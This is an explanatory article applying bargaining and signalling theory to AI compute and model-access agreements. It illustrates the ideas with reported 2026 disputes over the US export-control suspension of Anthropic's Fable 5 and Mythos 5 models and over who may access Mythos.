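# Credibility of a Partner's Stated Limits in AI Compute and Access Agreements

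## What kinds of limits do AI compute and access agreements contain, and what makes one credible?

An AI access agreement lets one party use another's chips, data centres or AI models on stated terms. The parties trade mostly in compute, the capacity to train AI models or run them for users, measured in chips, megawatts of electric power or operations performed. Chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers and governments all enter such agreements. During negotiations and throughout the deal, they tell each other the limits of what they will accept, ask for or do. For example, a seller names its lowest price, or a government asks to test a model and assures the developer that it wants nothing else. The other side has to decide how much to rely on these stated limits, usually before it can find out whether they are true.

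### What the parties trade and who can cut it off

The simplest deal is an outright sale of chips. Once the buyer has the hardware, the seller has little leverage beyond refusing the next order. A government can intervene earlier by forbidding the export. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, US export controls for years targeted the chips and tools behind AI rather than foreign access to AI itself.

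The largest AI developers also rent compute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) reports that the two companies account for about 89% of the total face value of the signed compute contracts in its tracker. Anthropic has signed for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, according to a funding announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. The owner of a rented cluster (a large group of chips that work together) keeps physical control of it and could shut the customer out, so the contract has to specify when the owner may do so.

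Customers of a served model hold even less, because the developer keeps the model on machines it owns or rents and customers send it requests over the internet. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software lost access to it, although neither they nor Anthropic had wanted to end the arrangement. A provider can make promises only for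 itself, but its customers also depend on any companies that rent it machines and on the governments with power over them all.

Some users get privileged access, meaning they get more than the public does or get it sooner. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic had limited its Mythos models to about 200 organisations, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Governments and outside testers may also get access to a model before its release. The developer can withdraw privileged access, but a government that has it may be able to block the model's sale.

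### Four kinds of stated limit

An offer limit states the most a party will give. Examples are Anthropic's restriction of Mythos to a list of chosen organisations and a seller's minimum price, which limits how much the seller will concede.

A demand limit is a party's promise to ask for nothing beyond what it has stated. For example, a government might ask a developer to let it test each new model before release, and promise never to ask for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and would let the government run its own copy.

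A use limit is a party's statement that the compute or model will not be used for a certain purpose. The provider may require it, or the user may promise it. For example, Anthropic, as the provider, refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

In a supply promise, a supplier says it will not withdraw compute or access before a given date or event. SpaceX's lease of computing capacity to Anthropic runs through May 2029, which makes it look like a supply promise, but either party may end it on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quoted.

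Whether a listener wants a stated limit to be true depends on the kind of limit and the listener's role. A buyer hopes that a stated minimum price is false, because then a better deal is available. A developer who hears a demand limit, or a tenant who hears a supply promise, hopes that it is true and stands to lose if it is not. A provider relies on a user's promise to respect a use limit, while a user who dislikes a provider's restriction may wonder whether the provider would drop it under pressure.

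### What there is to bargain over

Suppose a buyer values a year's use of a cluster at $10 billion, and the owner's next-best use of it, perhaps training its own models or serving another tenant, is worth $6 billion. These sums are realistic, since in July 2026 the press reported talks over a lease of about that size, as in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026).

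A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets without an agreement, including from its best alternative deal. The seller's is $6 billion. We assume the buyer's is zero, meaning that without this cluster it keeps its money and gains nothing. The surplus is the value the agreement creates beyond the sum of the two disagreement payoffs, here 10 − (6 + 0) = $4 billion. Any price between $6 billion and $10 billion leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the parties bargain over how to divide the $4 billion.

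The mathematician John Nash gave the standard answer. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, laid down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. There should be no other available deal that both sides prefer. Ruling out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway should make no difference. And if the two positions are symmetrical, the parties should gain equally. He proved that only one settlement meets these conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. At a price of *p* billion dollars the buyer gains 10 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 6:

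| Price ($bn) | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The product is largest at $8 billion, where each side gains $2 billion. When the parties can pay each other in money, Nash's solution always gives both the same profit, so it is called the even split. The price is then the midpoint between the cluster's value to the buyer and its value to the seller elsewhere, (10 + 6)/2 = 8.

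This midpoint depends on each side's outside options. If the buyer could rent another cluster on terms that left it $1 billion ahead, the surplus from this deal would shrink to $3 billion and the even-split price would fall to $7.5 billion. A seller with a poor alternative also has less bargaining power. SpaceX may have been in that position if its Colossus 1 cluster was as badly suited to training its own models as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reported.

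The even split is a benchmark, but it predicts real negotiations poorly. Nash assumed two highly rational bargainers of equal skill, each with full knowledge of what the other wants. Real negotiators rarely know the other side's figures, and they can shift the result in their favor.

### Would the party still do it?

The seller now announces that it will not go below $9 billion. If the buyer believes this, it will pay, since a gain of $1 billion is better than none, and the announcement will have moved $1 billion from buyer to seller. The buyer therefore has to decide whether to believe it.

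In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that inside the bargaining range, a party that insists on a figure would always take less rather than lose the deal, and the other party knows it. Threats have the same weakness, because they work only if the party making them can show that it would have a reason to carry them out after they had failed to deter. The test of a stated limit is therefore whether the party would still prefer to do what it said when the time comes.

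Suppose a seller announces a floor of $9 billion for a cluster that would earn $6 billion elsewhere, and the buyer offers $8.5 billion. Refusing would cost the seller $2.5 billion, so it will accept, which means the floor is not credible. The seller would also accept $7 billion, because that is still more than the cluster would earn elsewhere. The announced floor would be literally true only if the cluster's next-best use were worth $9 billion.

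Reinhard Selten later turned this reasoning into a formal condition. Schelling's work on credible commitments inspired it, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). The condition builds on the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player could do better by changing only its own. The plans "the seller refuses anything under nine" and "the buyer offers nine" form a Nash equilibrium. The buyer can do no better than offer nine given the seller's plan, and the seller, who receives an offer of nine, loses nothing by planning to refuse lower ones. The weakness is in how the seller would respond to a lower offer, a part of the game that is never reached under these plans. Selten required the plans to be an equilibrium in every such part, or subgame, as well as in the game as a whole. He named this requirement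 "subgame perfect" in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). The seller's plan does not meet it, because once the buyer has offered 8.5, refusing is a mistake.

The buyer's stated limit fails the same test. A buyer who says it will never pay more than $7 billion would still rather pay $9.5 billion than go without. The test therefore does not predict the price, but it does show that the seller's statement alone gives the buyer no reason to change its offer.

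A party can pass the test by changing what it will prefer later. Schelling imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will stop at $16,000. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. His limit is now true, and he only has to show the seller the bet. Suppose that the owner of the cluster similarly agrees to forfeit $1 billion if it rents the cluster for less than $9 billion. It would still accept $8.5 billion, because it would keep $7.5 billion after the forfeit and could get only $6 billion elsewhere. The forfeit raises its real floor from $6 billion to $7 billion. To make the announced floor true, the forfeit has to be at least $3 billion, the difference between that floor and the disagreement payoff.

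Other customers can serve the same purpose. In Schelling's account, "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else" is a real commitment when the other deals exist and the outcome is public. If the cluster's owner has six other tenants, each might win a discount of $0.5 billion on learning that this one paid $8.5 billion. Conceding would then cost the owner $3 billion to gain $2.5 billion, so the owner will refuse. If the price stays secret, the other tenants can't use it to win discounts, and the argument fails. Buyers who hear this defence from a cloud company can reasonably ask whether other customers would learn the price.

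Such a device can fail if the buyer offers the holder of the forfeit a modest sum to release the seller. The holder has reason to accept, since it gets nothing if the buyer pays nine. Even commitments that hold can do harm, because if the seller has bound itself to nine and the buyer to seven, they lose the full $4 billion. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, built a formal model on Schelling's idea in which backing down is costly. In that model, the two sides either make compatible demands and agree immediately, or make incompatible demands and delay agreement until costly concessions follow.

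### Hidden facts and changing incentives

A listener may doubt a stated limit for two reasons. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives both as main explanations for why states fight wars when a settlement would spare both sides the cost. The first is that a party has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. The second is a commitment problem, in which the parties cannot reach a deal they both prefer because at least one would later gain by breaking it.

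The seller knows whether the $9 billion floor is real, but the buyer may not. If another tenant has bid $9 billion, a buyer who holds out for $8 billion will lose the cluster. If the next-best use is worth $6 billion, a buyer who accepts the floor pays $1 billion more than the even split. The seller has reason to state the same floor in both cases, so the buyer needs evidence. Schelling observed that true claims are easier to prove than false ones, and a seller with a genuine rival bid can let an auditor see it.

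But disclosure can also harm the party that discloses. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of a country that could avert a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. The country keeps them out because they would also learn where the army is vulnerable, and war may follow. Their solution is for a party to reveal its information only to a counterpart that has bound itself to the agreed response. A cloud company may be similarly reluctant to open its books to prove one bid, because the books also show its costs.

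The dispute over Fable 5 began as an information problem. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account, and the public has not seen the evidence. If the disagreement was about how dangerous the model was, shared testing could narrow it, and the settlement took that approach. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June. Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity, as reported by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

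Customers still cannot know from this whether the government will order another shutdown. Bove listed that risk among the concerns about Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Even if officials now know everything about the model and sincerely intend to leave it alone, they keep the power to suspend it, and next year a security scare or an unrelated quarrel may give them a new reason to use it. More testing cannot fix this, because there is nothing hidden to find when officials give the assurance. The remedy has to change what officials could do or the consequences they would face for doing it. Anthropic asked for something like this on the day of the directive, when it called for a transparent statutory process, grounded in technical facts, for blocking unsafe models. A statute would limit the grounds on which an official could act, though it would not settle how dangerous a given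 jailbreak is.

Between companies, contract law can make a commitment credible. Schelling pointed out that a corporation's "right" to be sued is really its power to make a promise, because nobody would lend to it or deal with it otherwise. Anthropic, for example, expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on capacity from six partners, largely under deals that it cannot cancel, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. AIStockWire found that Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the compute, although it can leave if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. A supplier deciding whether to build for Anthropic therefore doesn't have to guess how much the company will want the capacity in five years, because Anthropic will owe the minimum even if demand falls.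 The supplier only has to worry about whether Anthropic will be able to pay.

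## How can a party tell a real limit from a bluff?

In the earlier example, a seller announces a floor of $9 billion and may or may not have a rival bid to back it. Suppose the buyer, based on what it knows of the market, puts the chance of a real floor at 30% before the announcement. It then has to decide how much the announcement should change that estimate.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Let *r* be the prior probability that the limit is real, *s* the chance that a party with a real limit would send the signal, and *b* the chance that a bluffer would send it. Once the buyer has seen the signal, the probability that the limit is real is

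*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

Assume a seller with a real floor always announces it. If 80% of bluffers make the same announcement, the buyer's belief that the floor is real rises from 30% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80), or about 35%. Now suppose the seller also invites an auditor to look for the rival bid, which every seller with a real floor would do but only 20% of bluffers would risk. The buyer's belief then rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or about 68%.

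The rule is easier to use with odds. The buyer starts at 3 to 7 and multiplies by *s*/*b*, which is 1.25 for the bare announcement and 5 for the audit. A signal that half of the sincere sellers and a tenth of the bluffers would send is as informative as the audit, because its ratio is also 5.

How likely the buyer thinks it is that the seller's price floor is real can decide what it should offer. Suppose the buyer values a cluster at $10 billion and can make one final offer of either $8 billion or $9 billion. The seller will accept $9 billion in any case, which leaves the buyer $1 billion ahead. An offer of $8 billion leaves the buyer $2 billion ahead if the seller is bluffing and with nothing if the floor is real. If the buyer thinks there is a 35% chance that the floor is real, offering $8 billion is worth 0.65 × 2 = $1.3 billion on average, so it should offer $8 billion. At 68%, that offer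 is worth only about $0.64 billion, so it should offer $9 billion. The bare announcement was some evidence of a real floor, but too weak to change the offer. Repeating it would not help, because a seller who has bluffed once will usually say the same thing again.

In a real negotiation, the buyer has to estimate *b* by asking what a bluffer would gain and risk by sending the signal.

### When talk alone is informative

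The announced floor is cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make and later contradict without penalty. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk*, against some economists, that such statements can still be informative, because listeners act on what they hear and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker too. In their example, a company has a demanding job and an easy one, and only the applicant knows how able she is. The company can believe her if she would be bored in the easy job when able and overwhelmed in the demanding one when not, because she then has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

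A customer in a compute deal has little reason to mislead a cloud company about whether it needs chips for training models or for serving users, because the customer would end up with the wrong chips. But it has a strong incentive to understate how much it can pay.

Many statements are only partly informative because the two sides have similar but not identical interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a speaker who knows some quantity and a listener who has to act on it. In equilibrium, the speaker reports only which of several ranges the quantity lies in, and the listener learns more when their interests are closer.

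When a partner states a limit on its demand, a rough figure can deserve more trust than a precise one. Suppose a government office needs between 0 and 100 megawatts of an AI company's compute, and the company considers every amount equally likely. The company wants to supply exactly what the office needs, but the office would like 10 megawatts more. Each side is worse off the further the supply is from the amount it wants. An exact figure from the office would not be credible, because the company would suspect padding, and if the company subtracted a fixed amount, the office would pad further. But the office can credibly say "under 30" or "over 30", and the company then supplies the middle of that range, 15 or 65 megawatts. An office that needs 25 would like 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "under 30". The line falls at 30 because an office that needs exactly 30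 would like 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. If the office wanted 25 megawatts more than it needed, the line would fall to zero and the company would learn nothing from its statements.

When the two sides are negotiating only over price, their interests usually differ too much for a stated limit to be credible. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) studies a seller who can commit to a posted price but to nothing else. It proves that when she has one good and one buyer, no talk beforehand makes either better off. Every buyer would send whichever message brings the lowest price, so the seller learns nothing from it.

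Talk about matters other than limits can help both sides. In one example, a dealer has a single car that cost her $30, and the buyer does not yet know its colour. Half of buyers are "sticklers", who will pay $40 for their preferred colour and nothing for the other. The rest are "enthusiasts", who will pay $48 for their preferred colour and $46 for the other. Without talk, the dealer charges $46 and sells only to enthusiasts. If buyers first say which colour they prefer, she can charge $40 when the car matches and sell to both types. Her average profit rises from $8 to $9, and buyers' average gain rises from $0.50 to $2. Buyers have no reason to lie, because on average a false answer would leave them no better off than a true one. A company that names the chips or region it prefers before it knows what a supplier has available is in a similar position.

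Even when talk could be informative, a listener may rationally ignore it. If the listener ignores what is said, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, so the listener is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd among people who share a language. They think people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk captured more of the available gains than theory allows for self-interested players. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

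### What a round price reveals

A seller's statement about price can be credible if the seller also cares about selling quickly. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) lists *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) among the models built on this idea. A seller with a low minimum price may admit that it is flexible and accept a lower price in exchange for a better chance of a deal, while a seller with a high minimum would lose by admitting the same thing.

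Backus and his co-authors looked for this behaviour on eBay, where sellers can post a price and invite lower offers. They studied 10.5 million collectibles listings from June 2012 to May 2013, with asking prices between $50 and $550. About 2.8 million received an offer and 2.1 million sold. They suspected that a round asking price signalled flexibility, so they compared listings at exact multiples of $100 with listings at nearby prices.

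Listings with round prices received offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. They also sold about 10 to 14 days sooner, when the average sale took 39 days. Backus and colleagues also found that sellers who had asked a round price were more likely to accept an offer of a given size and made lower counter-offers. So buyers who read a round price as a sign of flexibility were right.

Goods with round prices might be worse in ways that buyers can see but researchers cannot. To check, researchers compared offers from British and American buyers on British listings that also appeared on the American site. A price of £100 looks round to a British buyer, but the American site converts it into an uneven number of dollars. For the same items, British buyers offered about £2 less than Americans at £100 and about £17 less at £400, relative to what each group offered at nearby prices. These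 effects are smaller than the original ones, so the quality of the goods may explain part of the original gap. However, American buyers could also see the price in pounds once they clicked on the item, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

A chip owner loses revenue every week its chips sit unrented, so it too may have reason to signal flexibility. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that its position is strong. But there is little reason to expect effects as large as eBay's in a $10 billion lease. In Illinois house sales, where the stakes are higher and professional agents advise the sellers, the same researchers found that round asking prices were associated with sale prices only about 0.15% lower, or roughly $600.

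Free-form messages also seem to help. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users, but not mobile users, attach a message to an offer. In *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) estimate that this cut the rate of failed negotiations by 14% among people who sent messages because the option was available. People began writing messages immediately, but the benefit took longer to appear.

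### Four ways to pay for credibility

When interests conflict too sharply for talk, a party can make its signal costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a government to do this. It can tie its hands, so that it will suffer later if it breaks its word, or it can sink costs by spending money now that it will not get back. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by asking when the party pays and whether the payment depends on what it does afterwards:

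| | Cost is the same whatever the party does | Cost depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Party pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Party pays later | Instalment cost | Tied hands |

Suppose a company wants to lease chips and promises the provider that it will not sublet them to a military contractor. The company would earn $200 million from the lease if it kept the promise and $500 million if it broke it.

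The company could incur a sunk cost by paying $50 million for an outside security audit before the lease begins. This proves little, because a company that means to cheat would pay it too. The provider cannot fix the problem by demanding more, because a sincere company would refuse to pay more than $200 million, while a cheat would pay up to $500 million. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a state that promises not to exploit a future lead in AI, because the state that intends to break the promise has the most to gain from being believed.

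An instalment cost could be $10 million a year for staff and software that account for how the company uses the chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists such accounting tools among its AI examples of instalment costs. Like the audit, the payment doesn't distinguish an honest company from a cheat, since a cheat would pay it too. It is useful mainly because the records might expose a breach.

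The company could tie its hands by signing a contract that makes it pay $350 million if it sublets the chips. Cheating would then leave it with $150 million, less than the $200 million it earns by honouring the promise, while a sincere company pays nothing. It could instead use a reducible cost, putting the $350 million into escrow at the start and getting it back when the lease ends if it hasn't sublet the chips. The incentive is the same, and the provider doesn't have to sue for the money, but even a sincere company has to do without $350 million for the length of the lease. Both devices depend on someone noticing the breach. If the provider would catch only half of all breaches, the penalty or deposit has to exceed $600 million to deter cheating.

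Sunk costs separate real limits from bluffs better when sincere parties gain more than bluffers from being believed. Suppose two customers tell a data-centre developer that they will take a new site. One expects to earn $1 billion there. The other only wants a quotation, because showing it to its current supplier might save $50 million. A non-refundable reservation fee of $100 million would tell them apart, because only the first customer expects to gain more than the fee.

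Quek designed the reducible cost with threats in mind. A government that builds bomb shelters would suffer less in a future war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. The owner of the $9 billion cluster could similarly strengthen a threat to keep the machines for training its own models. Suppose this alternative is worth $6 billion after subtracting $1 billion for the engineering work it requires. If the owner pays for that work in advance, walking away becomes worth $7 billion, and its real floor rises by $1 billion.

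In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff in equilibrium, whether they sink costs or tie their hands. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this also makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do not always follow this logic and called this a puzzle.

Quek tested how people react to the four costs in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that country X had threatened war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each saw one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. Quek reports these average ratings:

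| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs raised credibility at the low level. For the other three types, a low cost did no better than no cost, perhaps because it suggests weak commitment. High sunk costs and tightly tied hands did raise the ratings. According to the published abstract, every type can work when the cost is high, but the evidence for instalments is weak. High instalment costs did better than low ones, but their advantage over no cost was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.147).

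Ratings are safer to compare along a row than down a column. A costless threat should be equally credible in all four experiments, yet its rating runs from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of each scenario must have affected the ratings. The participants were also members of the public judging an imaginary war threat, with no money at stake. In an earlier experiment with real payoffs, Quek found that recipients of a threat were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had sunk a cost. A company that posts a deposit therefore cannot assume that the other side will draw the right conclusion from it without help.

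### "We cannot" and "we will not"

When a supplier tells a customer "we cannot serve you," it is making a claim about its machines and contracts that it may be able to prove. If it says "we will not," it is describing a choice, which the customer has to judge by the supplier's incentives. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates research on cheap talk from models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot fake it. Delivery schedules and usage records come close to the kind of evidence in those models.

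A stated limit is suspicious when the party could easily prove it but doesn't. For example, if suppliers have anywhere from 0 to 100 megawatts to spare and all want to look fully booked, the one with nothing to spare will show its records. The one with 10 megawatts will then show its own so that customers don't group it with suppliers that have more, and the same reasoning applies to the next one up. In the end, only the supplier with 100 megawatts has nothing to gain from disclosure. A real supplier may still keep its books closed to keep its costs private. The customer can then ask for something narrower, such as an auditor's statement that no suitable capacity is free this quarter.

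Usage caps are often the easiest thing to check. A provider that is short of compute has to ration it, so its existing customers should be facing caps, queues or higher prices. If it is raising their caps, or signing new customers of the same size, it has capacity and has chosen to use it elsewhere. Supply contracts show what other compute it could draw on, and a provider that is paying for idle machines cannot credibly claim a shortage.

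Delivery dates make a claimed capacity limit testable. If a provider says it cannot serve a customer until a new data centre opens in March, it should stop refusing soon after March. The customer should ask when the chips will be running, since a contract for a gigawatt may deliver no computing capacity for a year or more after it is signed.

A provider's claim about its capacity can be true and still depend on a choice it has made. Suppose a provider has 100 megawatts for a certain model, and its 50 customers use 1.2 megawatts each, or 60 in all. It says it cannot take on another 70 customers. At the present rate of use that is correct, because 120 customers would need 144 megawatts. But it could serve all 120 if it capped each at 0.83 megawatts. The provider is choosing not to cut its present customers' supply to make room. It may have a good reason, but the parties can negotiate about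 that choice.

### The dispute over access to Mythos

In spring 2026, officials and commentators offered both security and a shortage of compute as reasons for limiting access to one model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos, a model that is strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure, and later proposed adding roughly 70 more. The White House objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Officials cited security. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work, although the Journal attributed this to only one person. Separately, David Sacks and other White House advisers speculated that a shortage of compute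 was one reason Anthropic had kept the initial release so small.

If security was the real objection, officials should have cared about who the 70 new users were and how well they could protect their access, and extra chips would not have resolved the objection. The security concern had some basis, since Anthropic was already investigating possible unauthorised use of Mythos. If officials were worried about the government's share of compute, it would hardly have mattered who the new users were, and the objection should have faded once Anthropic had more capacity or guaranteed the government a fixed amount. A shortage in April was plausible because the capacity from Anthropic's recent deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to come online.

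Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations counts somewhat against Sacks's theory of its motives. Suppose an observer initially saw a 50% chance that a compute shortage had limited the first release to 50 organisations. A company short of compute might propose such an expansion perhaps 20% of the time, if it expected new chips soon or meant to cap usage tightly. A company that had compute to spare and had started small for safety might do so 60% of the time. On these illustrative figures, the probability that compute was the constraint falls to 25%. The drop should be smaller if Anthropic expected the White House to refuse, because the proposal would then have committed the company to very little.

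Access to Mythos models still grew, reaching about 200 organisations by June according to NDTV Profit, and Anthropic was also offering Fable 5 to the public. Unless Anthropic had gained a good deal of capacity since April, a lack of compute seems unlikely to have ruled out another 70 users. But the model had changed since the April preview, and a newer version may need less compute per task.

The June export-control directive fits the security explanation much better, because it barred users by nationality, and a foreign customer needs no more chips than an American one. The settlement at the end of the month also supports that explanation, because it provided for advance testing and a common scale for jailbreaks, neither of which adds compute. This is good evidence of what officials wanted in June but weaker evidence of what they wanted in April, when the model was different and there was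 less capacity to share.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises CNBC reporting that, by July, the government had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Mythos programme and a similar one at OpenAI. A fear that Anthropic was short of compute would not explain why officials wanted to approve OpenAI's partners too. Concern about security would explain it, but so would a wish to control the companies, and the list of approvals alone is not enough to tell which. The White House called participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. The dispute matters to any company that is refused access, because Anthropic could still change its mind if the arrangement is voluntary, but otherwise the company needs to persuade the government.

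The compute explanations for April have been neither confirmed nor ruled out. The Journal gave no figures for how much capacity Mythos users consumed, what caps they faced or how much the government needed. With those figures and the dates when new clusters started running, an outsider could check whether 120 organisations would have crowded out federal agencies. Anthropic could have run a quicker test by offering to reserve a fixed amount of compute for the government by contract. Officials worried mainly about capacity would have had reason to accept. If officials had kept objecting, Anthropic would have learned that more chips would not change their answer.

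## How long should a party hold out against one that says it will not move?

Checks and costly signals often leave some doubt about whether a stated limit is real. A buyer who still suspects that a $9 billion floor is a bluff can either pay or wait to see whether the cluster's owner gives way. Waiting hurts both, because the buyer's models go untrained and the owner's chips earn less than they could. How long the buyer should wait depends on how likely the owner is to be a committed type, a party that will never accept less than it has demanded. It also depends on what the owner thinks about the buyer.

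### Why binding oneself can pay

A forfeit is only one way a party can gain strength by giving up its freedom to retreat. Schelling's other examples include union leaders who tell their members that the company could easily pay $2, and that negotiators who settle for much less are incompetent. When management offers $1.60, the leaders can't accept without risking their positions, and management knows it. A negotiator can also be bound by instructions that nobody has time to change. For example, a cloud company's sales team might say that the board has set a minimum price and won't meet again until after the buyer needs the chips.

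If only one side can bind itself to an offer, it can take nearly the whole surplus. If both can, each may do so without knowing that the other already has. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, where a signature makes an offer final. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale. A party known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage here, because the other side cannot deter it from signing by signing first.

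Vincent Crawford modelled this danger formally in 1982. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024) summarises his model as a two-stage game. Both parties announce demands, then each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down and decides whether to do so. If the demands are incompatible and neither party backs down, the deal is lost. *On the Limits of Disagreement* (Dutta, 2010) notes that Schelling argued only informally that attempts to commit to a demand lead to disagreement, and that a formal answer has to specify what makes an attempt succeed.

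In a model that Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published in 2008, each party can either try to commit to a demand or wait, and attempts to commit fail at random. According to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), both sides try to commit to taking the entire surplus in the model's only equilibrium.

The cluster from the earlier example, with its surplus of $4 billion, shows why. Suppose that an attempt to bind oneself succeeds half the time. A party that alone succeeds takes everything, two parties that both succeed lose the deal, and two that are both still free to move split the surplus evenly. The average gains, in billions of dollars with the owner's first, are:

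| | Buyer stays flexible | Buyer tries to bind itself |
|---|---|---|
| Owner stays flexible | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Owner tries to bind itself | 3, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Each party does better by trying to bind itself, whatever the other does. So both try, and a quarter of the time they lose a deal that both wanted. Each would be $0.5 billion better off on average if neither could bind itself.

People who can commit to a minimum seem to demand less than theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Jena divide €12 over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer received €2 and the responder nothing, so the pair gained €10 by agreeing. In two versions of the game, the responder could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share. A self-interested responder should have insisted on €10, since the proposer would do no better by refusing, but none did. The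 minimums averaged about €6.45, and the most common was €6, an even split. By the late rounds, pairs in these versions captured almost all the available gains, while pairs without commitments were still failing to agree in some cases.

Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this restraint. But both players can easily see how to divide €12 fairly. The buyer and owner of a cluster may not know each other's figures, and each can sincerely believe it is asking for half.

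### When a last offer need not be the last

If a seller has no way to bind itself to an offer, it can always make another, so the buyer has reason to refuse the current one and wait.

In 1972, the economist Ronald Coase considered a government selling land. After selling to the people who will pay most, it is tempted to cut the price for everyone else. Buyers who foresee the cut won't pay the high price. The Coase conjecture is that a seller who can change its price very often, and cannot commit not to, loses nearly all its bargaining power. It sells almost immediately, at about the lowest value any buyer might place on the good. *Durable Goods Monopoly with Free Disposal* (2025) starts with a data broker facing the same problem, since its customer may turn down today's offer in the hope of a better one.

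Suppose the owner of the cluster knows only that the buyer values it at somewhere between $6 billion and $10 billion, with every figure equally likely. If the owner could commit to a single price, it would ask for $8 billion and sell half the time. Now let it make a new offer every week, with each week's delay costing both sides 1% of their gains. Buyers with high values accept first, so each refusal tells the owner that the buyer's value is lower than it might have been, and the owner cuts its price. Let *δ* be the share of a gain that survives the delay between offers, here 0.99. In the equilibrium that Wolitzky works out, the owner's opening price lies this far up the range from $6 billion to $10 billion:

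√(1 − *δ*) × (1 − √(1 − *δ*)) / *δ*

That comes to 9% of the range, or a price of about $6.36 billion. If the owner could make a new offer every day, it would open at about $6.15 billion. Being able to revise its price quickly costs the owner most of its profit.

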